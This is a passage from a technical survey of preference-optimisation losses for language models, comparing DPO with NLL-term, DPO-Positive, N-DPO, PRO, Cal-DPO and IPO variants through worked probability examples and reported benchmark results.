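Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking DPO* that a policy can offset this penalty by making the rejected response even less probable, because the penalty sits inside the same logarithm as the margin. In the four-response example, lowering B from 0.005 to 0.001 while A stays at 0.02 brings the displaced policy's loss back to 0.22. With a larger λ, B must be smaller, but the policy can still offset the penalty. By contrast, under the combined loss with α at 0.2, a policy that gives A a probability of 0.02 has a loss of at least 0.78, whatever B's probability. In a toy task with four prompts and four responses to each, Cho and colleagues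 found that DPO-Positive, like DPO, could still raise the probability of responses outside the data.

In the loss, Bounded-DPO replaces the policy's probability for the rejected response with a mixture of the policy's and the reference model's probabilities. The mixture can't fall to zero, which limits how much suppressing the rejected response can lower the loss. As long as every training step lowers the loss, the chosen response provably keeps at least a fixed fraction of its reference probability. However, the loss for a single pair is lowest when the chosen response has all the probability, so the method, like the NLL term, guards against displacement but not inflation.

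### Large gains on reasoning problems

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) provide the best-known evidence for the NLL term in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. They trained Llama-2-70B-Chat on three sets of questions with known answers: GSM8K (grade-school maths), MATH (competition maths) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science). For each GSM8K training question, the model wrote 30 solutions. The researchers then paired solutions that had the correct final answer, as chosen responses, with solutions that had a wrong one, as rejected responses. They formed up to ten pairs per question, 55,000 to 60,000 in all.

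They set β to 0.1 and α to 1, and divided the NLL by the length of the response. They then repeated the procedure with solutions from the newly trained model. The table shows test accuracy after the first round, when every method could use the same pairs.

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| Supervised training on chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3% | 83.5% | 10.5% |
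| Supervised training on chosen solutions only | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| DPO with the NLL term | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |

Later rounds raised these last figures to 81.6%, 86.7% and 20.8%. Removing the term lowered GSM8K accuracy by more than 11 points, and supervised training beforehand did not make up for the loss. The term has to be applied during preference training, when DPO is lowering the likelihood of the correct solutions.

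Preventing that fall can't fully explain the gains, though. Under plain DPO, the likelihood of the chosen solutions fell on GSM8K but rose slightly on ARC-Challenge and MATH, where the term still added 2 and 5 points respectively. On MATH, supervised training alone produced 4.3 of the 5.2 points gained in the first round, so most of the benefit there may come from imitating correct solutions.

The likelihood curves also show why supervised training alone fell short on GSM8K. Training on the chosen solutions raised the likelihood of the rejected ones almost as much, even though the rejected solutions were not in the training data. This inflation across responses came from the same loss that the NLL term adds to DPO. In the combined run, the DPO term counteracted it, so the likelihood of the chosen solutions rose while that of the rejected ones fell.

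These tasks suit the NLL term unusually well. Making a correct solution to a maths problem more probable is good, even if many other correct solutions exist. The chosen solutions also came from the model itself, so they were already fairly probable. Pang and colleagues say it is unclear whether the term is necessary when the responses come from other models, or whether the method would work for general instructions with no clear best answer. Even with an answer key, some chosen solutions contain bad reasoning. A random guess on a four-way multiple-choice question is right a quarter of the time, and the NLL term then trains the model to reproduce the bad reasoning that came with it.

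The result did not hold in a similar setting. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) also used repeated rounds of DPO, training models to solve maths problems over several turns, but adding the NLL term made the results worse. The best model had three epochs of supervised fine-tuning before DPO, so it may have had little left to gain from more imitation. The paper describes the term as raising the log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses and attributes the same pattern to Pang and colleagues, but in their GSM8K run the log-probabilities of rejected responses fell.

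### How large the weight should be

Cho and colleagues argue that no single weight solves the problem, because DPO's gradient shrinks during training and the NLL term eventually dominates at any fixed weight. They plotted the combined loss for a pair whose responses start with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. With α at 0.01 or 0.1, the loss behaved like DPO's and left displacement possible. An α of 1 gave the intended shape, but an α of 10 moved the policy far from the reference model.

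With the common settings of β at 0.1 and α at 1, an NLL term that uses the total log-probability pushes up the chosen response at least ten times as strongly as DPO does. Pang and colleagues used these settings but averaged the NLL over the response. For a response of 200 tokens, averaging reduces the NLL push from 1 to 0.005, a tenth of DPO's initial push of 0.05. The NLL term then overtakes DPO only when the margin reaches about 2.9. The argument that a fixed weight eventually dominates still holds, but training may stop before that happens.

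A published weight for the negative log-likelihood term means little unless we know whether the term is averaged over tokens, because averaging divides its effect by the length of the response. Averaging also gives each token in a 100-token answer ten times the weight of a token in a 1,000-token answer, whereas all tokens count equally without it.

For general chat, the best weight may be much smaller than for maths. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) compared five weights from 0.01 to 0.5 on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, and 0.03 did best. At 0.5, the NLL term was about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training, which implies an NLL of roughly 1.4 nats. That is plausible as an average per token but far too low for a whole response, so the NLL is probably averaged over tokens, as in Pang and colleagues'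 work, and the weights can be compared directly with their weight of 1.

A poorly weighted negative log-likelihood term may do more harm than the displacement it is meant to correct. When Im and colleagues trained OLMo-7B-SFT, plain DPO lowered its average score on seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks by 1.58 points. DPO with the added term lowered it by 4.89 points, and the score on science questions fell by 12.8. Across three models and three preference datasets, DPO with the term also scored below plain DPO in eight of nine cases.

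### The Llama 3 recipe and its successors

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta describes a widely copied training recipe that includes a small NLL term, weighted at 0.2. The term is meant to keep the format of the model's answers intact and to stop the chosen responses from losing likelihood.

The recipe also excludes special formatting tokens from the DPO loss, such as the headers that mark whose turn it is and the token that ends a response. Both responses in a pair contain these tokens, so DPO raises a token's likelihood in one response while lowering it in the other. When the developers left these tokens in, some models repeated text at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly, and the developers suspect that the conflicting updates were responsible. Words shared by both responses cause the same problem, but even a small error on the end token is easy to notice because the model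 stops too early or doesn't stop at all.

Several open recipes from 2025 and 2026 keep an NLL term. China Telecom's team copied both parts of the Llama 3 method for its TeleChat2 models. The *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) gives a weight of 0.2 with β at 0.1, calls the term crucial for performance and repeats the explanation about shared tokens. Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues used a weight of 1 in *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) to train agents on multi-turn games and puzzles such as Wordle and Battleship. Their chosen responses were whole episodes in which the agent succeeded in the fewest turns. They added the term because plain DPO can lower the probability of those episodes.

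Developers of models that take both images and text often use Mixed Preference Optimization, which adds two losses to DPO: one for the quality of each response on its own, and an NLL term. *Skywork R1V2* (2025) averages the NLL term over the response and credits the InternVL models with showing that the method works. *RiverONE* (2026) uses the same three-part loss and says that the NLL term prevents reward hacking and maintains fluency. The term can prevent reward hacking by displacement at most, because an inflated policy already raises the likelihood of chosen responses.

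*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) keeps only DPO and a supervised term. It deliberately leaves out the averaging so that the supervised term is similar in magnitude to the DPO term. It also wraps the likelihood in a sigmoid, as −α log σ(log π(y_c|x)). Responses of realistic length have tiny probabilities, so this expression has almost the same gradient as the plain NLL.

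The Bielik family of Polish language models uses DPO-Positive instead. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) also reports that reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on Polish preferences did no better than DPO. For the smaller models in *Bielik v3 Small* (2025), DPO-Positive consistently beat DPO, SimPO and another variant, ORPO, on Polish benchmarks. *Bielik 11B v3* (2026) still lists DPO-Positive alongside ordinary DPO, now with more than 114,000 preference examples.

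The loss in *Olmo 3* (2025) has no NLL term and averages each log-ratio over the length of the response, with β at 5. Its developers limit over-optimisation by tuning the learning rate and the number of preference pairs. They found that performance on each task improved up to some point and then got worse with further training. Choosing when to stop training limits both displacement and inflation but does not correct either.

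These reports show what developers chose, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with and without the term. Most developers adopted a value from an earlier paper, and their recipes differ in so many other ways that we can learn little about this one choice from their final scores.

### The supervised loss as an adversary

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, give the NLL term a theoretical justification. A finite set of comparisons is compatible with many reward functions. They may agree on the responses in the data and differ wildly on others, so a policy that trusts one of them can end up favouring text that only appears to be good. The researchers therefore look for the policy that does best against the least favourable reward function:

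max over π, min over r: η · E[ r(x, y) − r(x, y_b) − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ) ] + L(r)

The response y comes from the policy and y_b from a baseline policy. L(r) is the Bradley–Terry loss on the preference data. An imaginary adversary chooses the reward function r to make the policy look as bad as possible compared with the baseline, but L(r) penalises reward functions that contradict the data. The number η weights the comparison with the baseline.

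Solving this directly would be impractical. Under certain conditions on the set of reward functions, which linear rewards satisfy, the order of the maximum and the minimum makes no difference. One can then fix r and find the best policy for it, which is the problem DPO already solves. The expected reward minus the KL penalty comes to β log Z(x), leaving

min over r: η · E[ β log Z(x) − r(x, y_b) ] + L(r)

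DPO expresses r as β log( π(y_b|x) / π_ref(y_b|x) ) + β log Z(x). With this substitution, the two normalisers cancel, the first part becomes −ηβ log π(y_b|x) plus a constant, and L(r) becomes the DPO loss. The total is the DPO loss plus an NLL term on the baseline's responses, weighted by ηβ. If the baseline is the distribution of chosen responses, this is the combined loss.

Liu and colleagues prove a bound on how far the resulting policy's average true reward can fall below that of any policy whose responses the data cover well. With N preference pairs, the gap is at most proportional to 1/√N. The bound also contains the factor (1 + e^R)², where R is the largest possible reward. This factor is about 14 if rewards run from 0 to 1, but nearly 500 million if they run from 0 to 10. In the proof, η and β are both proportional to 1/√N, so the weight on the NLL term shrinks roughly as 1/N, and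 the result does not support a fixed weight of 0.2 or 1.

The proof is about avoiding responses that the data don't cover, whether they are good or bad. The paper illustrates this with three responses worth 1, 0.5 and 0, and one comparison, in which the first beat the second. DPO can move half the probability to the third response, while the added term moves all of it to the first. The unseen response is the worst one here, but in the four-response example the unseen response, C, is the best, and avoiding unseen responses removes it too.

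Using the initial model's own responses as the baseline, an alternative the researchers mention, would change the direction of the remedy. The term would then penalise any policy that makes those responses, including C and D, less probable. With a weight of 0.2, it would add 0.01 to the intended policy's loss relative to the reference model's, 0.06 to the displaced policy's and 0.14 to the inflated policy's, and the intended policy would have the lowest loss. But the guarantee requires the preference data to cover the baseline, and the data contain no comparison with C or D.

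The experiments applied the NLL term to the chosen responses, with η set to 0.005. If the weight is ηβ, as in the formula, the term's gradient on the chosen response's log-likelihood starts at 1% of DPO's. The chosen responses ended with notably higher likelihoods than under plain DPO, in one model based on Mistral 7B and another based on Gemma 7B. GPT-4 preferred these models' answers to plain DPO's in 56% and 54% of comparisons, respectively. With 150 comparisons each, the standard error is about 4 points, so neither result clearly differs from chance. On AlpacaEval 2.0, after a correction for answer length, the Mistral model's win rate rose from 21.2% to 23.3% and the Gemma model's from 15.4% to 15.5%. All the differences favour the added term, but they are small.

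### When a good response has few comparisons

The guarantee does not cover the three-response problem of Rashidinejad and Tian, in which a misleading label causes DPO to worsen a policy that was already the best available. The problem is a bandit, a simplified decision problem with a fixed set of options and no prompts. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that the same happens when DPO includes a supervised term, whatever the term's weight and however many comparisons the dataset contains beyond the first two.

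The NLL term can't correct the misleading label because it acts only on chosen responses. It makes those more probable, which takes even more probability away from the response that should have kept it.

This does not contradict Liu and colleagues. Their method is meant to perform about as well as policies that the data cover, and here the data hardly cover the best policy. The model loses knowledge it had before preference training because the comparisons do not happen to confirm it.

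The supervised term may help with the opposite error, in which a bad response wins a rare comparison by chance. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that DPO, IPO and SimPO can all fail in that case, sometimes losing more than 0.15, but their theorem does not cover DPO with a supervised term. If the term does help, it is probably because it averages over all chosen responses, so one lucky win among many comparisons has little influence on it. DPO alone can keep widening the margin for that single pair.

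### Abilities outside the training pairs

An NLL term protects the text it trains on, but *ECHO* found that a collapse could move to positions after the end of the chosen answer. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* also found damage in tasks that the preference pairs did not include.

That experiment used Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, and 549 training pairs about company financial filings. In most pairs, the chosen response was a long analytical answer and the rejected one was a shortened version without the figures and dates. The loss averaged over tokens, and β and the weight on the NLL term were both 0.5. The researcher, Ye Yuan, trained the model eight times with different random seeds and tested it on 160 questions for each of three tasks.

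| Task | Before DPO | After DPO | Change in log-probability of the correct answer (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting details of a filing | 97.5% | 97.0% | −0.15 |
| Writing a structured tool call | 98.8% | 95.2% | −1.04 |
| Sorting a request into one of five categories | 93.8% | 63.6% | −1.47 |

The likelihood of the chosen responses barely changed, so by the usual measure the term had prevented displacement. But correct answers to all three tasks became less probable, and the score on the sorting task fell by 30 points.

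Sorting requires a reply of only a few words, whereas the preferred response in most of the pairs was long. Some errors were invented categories, written in the right style but not on the list. These were most frequent when the margin was about 3 and became rarer with further training, while the model chose the wrong category from the list increasingly often. The pairs contained no examples of sorting or extraction, yet the model could still do extraction, so missing examples do not explain the difference between the tasks.

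Yuan did not run the same training without the NLL term, so the experiment cannot show whether the term reduced the damage, increased it or made no difference. Both parts of the loss change the model's weights, and the likelihood of the chosen responses can stay flat even when the two parts push strongly in opposite directions. A developer who monitored only that likelihood would have seen nothing wrong in any of the eight runs.

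## Penalising changes in likelihood in both directions

The NLL term and DPO-Positive guard against displacement, but neither discourages inflation. A penalty that grows whenever the pair's likelihood rises or falls can discourage both.

### A second condition on the pair

Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, describe the DPO loss as underspecified because it gives one equation for two unknowns, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. They add a second equation that holds the sum of the two probabilities, or of some increasing function of each, at its value under the reference model. The two probabilities then cannot both rise or both fall. A positive margin means that the chosen response's probability has grown by a larger factor than the rejected one's, so the former must rise and the latter must fall.

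N-DPO, the method of Im and colleagues, turns this condition into a penalty. In its simplest form, it adds to the DPO loss

λ · ( log( [ π(y_c|x) + π(y_r|x) ] / [ π_ref(y_c|x) + π_ref(y_r|x) ] ) )²

The penalty is zero when the pair's total probability has not changed, and it is the same whether the total doubles or halves. In the four-response example, the reference total is 0.20. With λ at 1, the penalty is 0.05 for the intended policy (total 0.25), 1.75 for the inflated one (0.75) and 4.32 for the displaced one (0.025). All three have the same DPO loss, so adding the penalty gives the intended policy clearly the lowest overall loss.

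### Why N-DPO averages over length

This form works badly on real responses. Suppose the chosen response has a log-probability of −120 nats and the rejected one −130. The rejected response then makes up about 1/22,000 of their combined probability, so the penalty would restrain the chosen response and have almost no effect on the rejected one. A rise of 0.05 nats on each of 200 tokens would also incur a penalty of 100λ, because it multiplies the response's probability by e¹⁰.

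N-DPO therefore replaces each response's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities. For example, a 200-token response with a log-probability of −120 nats gets a value of e^(−0.6), or about 0.55. The penalty then discourages changes in the pair's typical token likelihood. It no longer literally conserves probability, because two such values can add up to more than one. For consistency, N-DPO also averages the log-ratios in the DPO loss over length.

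Averaging over tokens keeps the penalty small. Suppose both responses are 200 tokens long and every token gains 0.05 nats. Each response becomes about 22,000 times more probable, but the penalty is only 0.0025λ. Im and colleagues selected values of λ from 0.025 to 0.1 for N-DPO, so the penalty would be at most 0.00025.

Let p_c and p_r be the two geometric means, P their sum, and ḡ_c and ḡ_r the gradients of the average token log-probabilities. The gradient of the penalty is

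2λ · log(P / P_ref) · ( (p_c/P) · ḡ_c + (p_r/P) · ḡ_r )

Training moves against this gradient, so the penalty raises the likelihood of both responses when the total has fallen and lowers both when it has risen. It works against displacement by raising the rejected response along with the chosen one, and about as strongly when their geometric means are similar. The DPO term has to separate the two.

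Im and colleagues point out that improbable tokens dominate this gradient, so the correction falls mainly on tokens whose probability has dropped furthest. They describe a token's contribution as inversely proportional to its probability, which overstates the effect. With a softmax output, the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is one minus its probability. It is 0.1 for a token with probability 0.9 and nearly 1 for a token with probability 0.001, a difference of about tenfold rather than the 900-fold that inverse proportionality would imply.

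### What the penalty achieved

Im and colleagues trained three models on UltraFeedback for one epoch. The table shows win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length. The figures in brackets are changes in the average score on seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks.

| Training | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.17% | 18.84% | 4.50% |
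| DPO | 23.66% (−2.80) | 21.72% (−3.25) | 8.96% (−1.58) |
| N-DPO | 25.48% (−0.98) | 24.97% (+3.04) | 9.88% (+0.72) |
| DPO with an NLL term | 20.11% (+3.88) | 4.12% (+0.53) | 2.69% (−4.89) |
| DPO-Positive | 18.22% (+0.81) | 15.92% (+1.38) | 4.42% (+1.28) |

N-DPO produced the best answers in all three models and also beat plain DPO on the benchmarks. DPO-Positive preserved benchmark scores better in two of the three models, but its answers were either barely better or worse than the starting model's.

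N-DPO also averages the DPO loss over length, so only part of the gain comes from the penalty. Im and colleagues kept the averaging and compared results with and without the penalty (λ = 0). The penalty added 1.9 points for Mistral, 0.9 for Llama and 0.7 for OLMo. The absolute scores in that comparison differ from those in the table, so only the differences are informative. For Llama, the penalty seems to account for less than a third of N-DPO's 3.25-point advantage over DPO.

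SimPO provides another test of the penalty, since it already averages over length and the penalty is the only change to its loss. Adding the penalty slightly lowered the win rate for Mistral (26.3% to 26.1%) and Llama (26.7% to 25.5%), but raised it for OLMo (5.2% to 8.7%). Llama's benchmark average rose by 2.6 points, while OLMo's fell by 4.1. Because these results are mixed, the evidence for the penalty comes mostly from DPO.

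### A few tokens account for most of the fall

In Llama, DPO lowered the likelihood of the chosen responses, while N-DPO kept it roughly level. The distribution of changes over all tokens looked much the same under both methods, but they differed in the outliers. N-DPO greatly reduced the largest drop in likelihood for any single token in each response.

In the other two models, Mistral and OLMo, tokens whose log-likelihood fell by more than 2 nats after DPO made up only 4.9% and 1.8% of the tokens measured. They nevertheless account for about two thirds of the net fall in each model, calculated by multiplying their number by their average loss. Many of these tokens are unremarkable. Full stops, line breaks and "the" were among the most frequent in Mistral, and line breaks alone made up nearly a fifth of them in OLMo. A lower probability for a line break may only mean that the model is now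 more likely to write longer paragraphs, which fits Im and colleagues' explanation of why DPO improves answers while the likelihood of chosen responses falls.

However, N-DPO did not always reduce the falls in likelihood. In Mistral, the average token lost 0.30 nats under DPO and 0.48 under N-DPO, and the average outlier went from −4.1 to −6.0. In OLMo, the outliers became milder, but the average token lost more than twice as much as under DPO. The N-DPO runs used learning rates about three times as high, which may explain some of this. The penalty is also weak, which probably contributes. With λ at 0.1, the value used for Mistral, a shared fall of 0.48 nats per token incurs a penalty of only 0.02. Both models still produced better answers when trained with N-DPO than with DPO, so keeping likelihood stable cannot fully explain the method's success.

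### The regulariser that standard DPO simplifies away

N-DPO adds a term to repair the loss. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* argues that DPO already contains the right term, but computes it on too few responses. For a single pair, the DPO loss splits exactly into

−log σ(margin) = −margin/2 + KL( ½ ‖ σ(margin) ) + log 2

The KL term here compares a fair coin with one that lands heads with probability σ(margin). It is zero when the margin is zero and grows as the margin moves away from zero in either direction, so it acts as a regulariser. The first part pushes the two responses apart with a force that never weakens. Swapping the labels reverses this push but leaves the KL term unchanged. Because the regulariser does not depend on preference labels, it can also be applied to responses outside the labelled pair.

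The paper proves a version of this split for the loss averaged over every pair of responses the data's source could produce. The complete regulariser compares the implicit reward of each response with that of every other, including C and D. Standard DPO estimates this regulariser from labelled pairs alone, so it does not penalise a shift shared by A and B.

With the complete regulariser, the optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of every unseen response by the same factor. Preferred responses get a larger factor and dispreferred ones a smaller factor. These factors average one under the reference model. With a single pair, the chosen response must therefore gain likelihood and the rejected one must lose it, which rules out both the inflated and the displaced policy.

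However, an optimum may not exist. The regulariser's pull on a response is bounded, while the push from the preference data is constant. If the regulariser's weight α is too small, the pull can never balance the push, and the policy keeps moving.

There are too many responses to compare every pair, so the method, PRO, groups all unseen responses into one *hyper response*. Its probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled responses, so calculating it requires no extra sampling. In the four-response example, C and D become a single response that starts at 0.80. The regulariser then compares only three items and still detects a shared rise or fall of A and B.

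For responses of realistic length, the hyper response has almost all the probability before and after training, so its implicit reward stays close to zero. The experiments fixed it at exactly zero. So in practice, PRO penalises each labelled response for moving away from its reference likelihood in either direction. The theorem about unseen responses applies to the complete regulariser, which the experiments did not use.

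PRO reduced the fall in likelihood and performed as well as DPO or better. Unlike methods that need pairs, it can also train directly on single responses labelled good or bad, because the preference part of its loss needs only one score per response. With 100 bad examples for every good one, it did about as well as with balanced data.

### Fixed targets for both rewards

A blunter approach gives each response its own target. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, add two squared errors to a ranking loss:

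( u − 1/(2β) )² + ( v + 1/(2β) )²

Here u and v are the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, log(π/π_ref). The targets come from assigning a true reward of +½ to every chosen response and −½ to every rejected one. With β = 0.1, the chosen response should gain 5 nats of log-likelihood and the rejected one should lose 5. At the start of training, the squared errors add up to 50, while the ranking loss is 0.69, so Cal-DPO is mostly a regression onto fixed targets.

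Rearranging the two squares shows what they do to the pair:

½ · ( u − v − 1/β )² + ½ · ( u + v )²

The first part sets a finite target for the difference between the log-ratios. The second part penalises any shift that both log-ratios share, and it is zero exactly when the logarithmic version of Asadi and colleagues' condition holds.

Xiao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback. DPO lowered its score on GSM8K maths problems from 28.1% to 21.8%, while Cal-DPO raised it to 34.9%. The implicit reward of the chosen responses stayed positive under Cal-DPO and fell below zero under DPO. On Reddit summaries, Cal-DPO beat the human-preferred summary 59.4% of the time, compared with 57.6% for DPO, 58.8% for DPO-Positive and 55.3% for DPO with an NLL term.

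A more careful comparison did not reproduce the advantage. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned the learning rate and β separately for eight methods. On Reddit summaries, Cal-DPO and DPO were nearly equal, at 91.4% and 91.2%. On the harder ArenaHard benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model won 15.2% of comparisons after Cal-DPO and 19.0% after DPO. With both that model and Mistral 7B, the four methods that score each response separately generally did worse than the four that depend on the difference between the two responses in a pair.

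Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that separate targets use some of the model's capacity to shift all the scores for a prompt together, which does not correct a wrong ranking. DPO's loss is unaffected by such shifts, which permits inflation and displacement but, if they are right, also makes DPO efficient. They tested neither PRO nor N-DPO, and N-DPO keeps the pairwise loss. PRO resembles Cal-DPO more closely once the hyper response's reward is fixed at zero.

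### Where the rest of the probability goes

Keeping the pair's total steady does not stop the probabilities of the other responses from changing. A fourth policy, "reshuffled", gives A 0.16, B 0.04, C 0.01 and D 0.79. A is still four times as probable as B, and their total is still 0.20, but nearly all of C's probability has moved to D. The table shows the penalties for all four policies, with β and every weight set to 1. The regulariser's figures are averages of the KL term, weighted by each response's reference probability.

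| Penalty | Intended | Inflated | Displaced | Reshuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-DPO, without length averaging | 0.05 | 1.75 | 4.32 | 0.00 |
| Squared sum of the log-ratios | 0.00 | 4.83 | 21.21 | 0.20 |
| Cal-DPO's two squared errors | 0.07 | 2.49 | 10.68 | 0.17 |
| Regulariser with a hyper response | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Complete regulariser | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Every penalty distinguishes the intended policy from the inflated and displaced ones, but only the complete regulariser detects the reshuffling. If C is worth 2 points, A is worth 1 and the others are worth 0, the reshuffled policy averages 0.18 points, far below the reference model's 0.90 and the inflated policy's 0.85. Yet N-DPO's penalty is lower for the reshuffled policy than for the intended one.

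A large rise in the likelihood of both responses can also be correct. Suppose a much stronger model wrote both A and B, and a careful judge scores A at 3 points, B at 2, and C and D at 0. If one point again equals a reward of ln 4, the best policy under the KL-penalised objective gives A a probability of 0.73 and B 0.18. B should gain probability even though it is the rejected response, because it is better than almost anything the model would otherwise write. N-DPO's penalty for this ideal policy is 2.29, higher than for the inflated policy. Its penalty is also about 1.1 for the ideal policy in the earlier case where C was the best response and A and B should have lost probability.

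All these penalties assume that the two responses in a pair are, on average, about as good as the model's other responses. This is most reasonable when the reference model wrote both responses, because the ratio π/π_ref averages exactly one over the reference model's samples. It is less reasonable on UltraFeedback, where other models wrote the responses.

Conserving log-probability is slightly too strict even for samples from the reference model, because their average log-ratio falls below zero as soon as the policy changes. A policy can keep u + v at zero on every training pair only by giving those pairs higher log-ratios, on average, than other samples from the same source.

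## IPO: a finite target for the margin

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* because a larger margin between the two responses' log-ratios always lowers the DPO loss. Like the later Cal-DPO, IPO sets a finite target for this margin, which limits how far training separates the responses. Unlike Cal-DPO, it doesn't penalise a shift shared by both log-ratios, so both responses can still become more or less likely together.

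### Unanimous labels and the KL penalty

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that wins 80% of comparisons with a rival has a reward 1.39 higher. If it wins 99%, its reward is 4.6 higher, and if it always wins, the difference is infinite. The optimal policy then gives the losing response zero probability, however large the KL penalty coefficient β is.

The DPO loss is 0.31 at a margin of 1, 0.0067 at 5 and 0.000045 at 10. With a larger β, a smaller log-ratio gap gives the same margin, but widening the gap still lowers the loss.

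Small samples of judgments about two responses are often unanimous, even though people rarely agree completely. If judges prefer one response 80% of the time, three independent judges will all choose it 51% of the time. Many datasets have only one label per pair, which makes the preference for every pair look unanimous.

RLHF has the same problem in principle, since a reward model also needs infinite rewards to fit unanimous labels. Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF suffers less in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps the rewards finite and the KL penalty effective. DPO has no separate reward model and so lacks this protection. The random-label experiment by Zhang and colleagues fits this explanation, because DPO memorised the random labels and an explicit reward model did not.

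### Deriving the target

Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the scale on which RLHF and DPO measure preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry model, both maximise the average log-odds of winning, log( q / (1 − q) ) for a win probability q, minus the KL penalty. Raising q from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3. IPO maximises the win probability itself, which can never exceed 1:

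maximise P( response from π beats response from μ ) − τ · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here μ is the policy that generated the training responses, and τ has the same role as β. "Identity" in the method's name means that the win probability enters the objective unchanged.

Let p(y) be the probability that response y beats a random response from μ. The objective then has the form of the RLHF objective with p(y) as the reward, so the optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by exp( p(y)/τ ) and rescales. Let h be the gap between the two log-ratios:

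h = log[ π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x) ] − log[ π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x) ]

At the optimum, the margin h equals ( p(y_c) − p(y_r) ) / τ. Both probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so h cannot exceed 1/τ.

Nobody knows p(y) exactly, but Azar and colleagues prove that individual labels can replace it. IPO then minimises the average of (h − I/τ)², where I is 1 if the first response in the pair won and 0 if it lost. The proof assumes both responses are independent draws from μ.

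Each preference pair supplies two of these errors. With the chosen response first, the label is 1 and the gap is h. With the rejected response first, the label is 0 and the gap is −h. The average of the two errors is

½ · ( h − 1/τ )² + ½ · h² = ( h − 1/(2τ) )² + constant

The IPO loss is the squared difference between the log-ratio gap and 1/(2τ). When τ is 0.1, the target gap is 5 nats. The table compares the slopes of the DPO and IPO losses as the gap grows. A negative slope means that training widens the gap.

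| Log-ratio gap (nats) | Slope of DPO loss, β = 0.1 | Slope of IPO loss, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.050 | −10 |
| 4 | −0.040 | −2 |
| 5 | −0.038 | 0 |
| 6 | −0.035 | +2 |
| 50 | −0.0007 | +90 |

Only the signs are comparable between columns, because the losses use different scales. Once the margin exceeds the target, IPO starts pushing the chosen response's likelihood down and the rejected one's up, whereas DPO's push weakens as the margin grows but never changes sign.

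### Bandit experiments

Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on bandits, small problems with a fixed set of responses and no prompts. In the simplest one, two responses start out equally likely and the first always wins. DPO's optimum gives the first response a probability of 1 at every τ. IPO's optimum gives it 99.3% when τ is 0.1, 62% when τ is 1 and 51% when τ is 10, so τ controls how far IPO's optimum is from the reference model.

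They then trained policies over three responses for 18,000 steps, on data that compared each pair once and in which one response won both its comparisons. DPO moved all the probability to that response at every τ they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the starting policy when τ was larger. They also report that DPO lowers the probability of a response that never wins to zero, regardless of τ. This case probably matters more for language models, because most possible responses appear in the data once or not at all, and many of those that appear once lose that comparison.

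The dataset printed for the experiment with a response that never wins is probably a misprint. In it, two responses each beat the other once and the third is never compared, so both losses are already at their minimum when all three responses are equally likely.

In a final test with four responses and some cyclical preferences, IPO favoured a response that beats each of the others 75% of the time. DPO favoured a response that beats one other 99% of the time but usually loses to the remaining two. If every pair is equally common, though, minimising either loss exactly should favour the response with the most wins overall, which is the one IPO favoured.

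### IPO and the three example policies

In the four-response example, the intended, inflated and displaced policies all have a gap of ln 4. Setting 1/(2τ) to ln 4 makes the IPO target equal to this gap, so all three trained policies have an IPO loss of zero. The reference model has a loss of 1.92, ignoring constants.

The slope is also zero, so training on this pair stops. If each response has its own adjustable score, IPO stops very close to the intended policy, whereas DPO keeps moving A towards 1. But if shared parameters have already produced the inflated policy, IPO leaves it unchanged.

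Azar and colleagues recognise this ambiguity. They prove that IPO has a single solution when μ can generate every response that the reference model can. In an appendix, they drop that condition for a problem with three responses, one of which appears in no comparison, and find infinitely many solutions. Online IPO draws pairs from the current policy, so its comparisons cover more responses.

Inflation along a response, by contrast, changes the gap. In the earlier example, small rises on 200 tokens added 10 nats to the chosen response's log-likelihood. The resulting gap is twice IPO's target of 5 nats at τ = 0.1, so IPO pushes it back towards the target, while DPO widens it further. A finite target therefore limits inflation along a response but not across responses.

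However, the target does not ensure that the margin comes from the right tokens. The judge chose the preferred response for its correct year, but the year contributes only 0.59 of the 5 nats. The other 4.41 must come from other tokens or from the rejected response. A smaller target would reduce this remainder, but it would also limit what the model can learn from pairs that differ greatly in quality.

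### Over-optimisation at three model sizes

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO, IPO and SLiC in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, first fine-tuned to summarise Reddit posts. For each loss and size, they tried seven values of β and trained for one pass through 92,000 preference pairs. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

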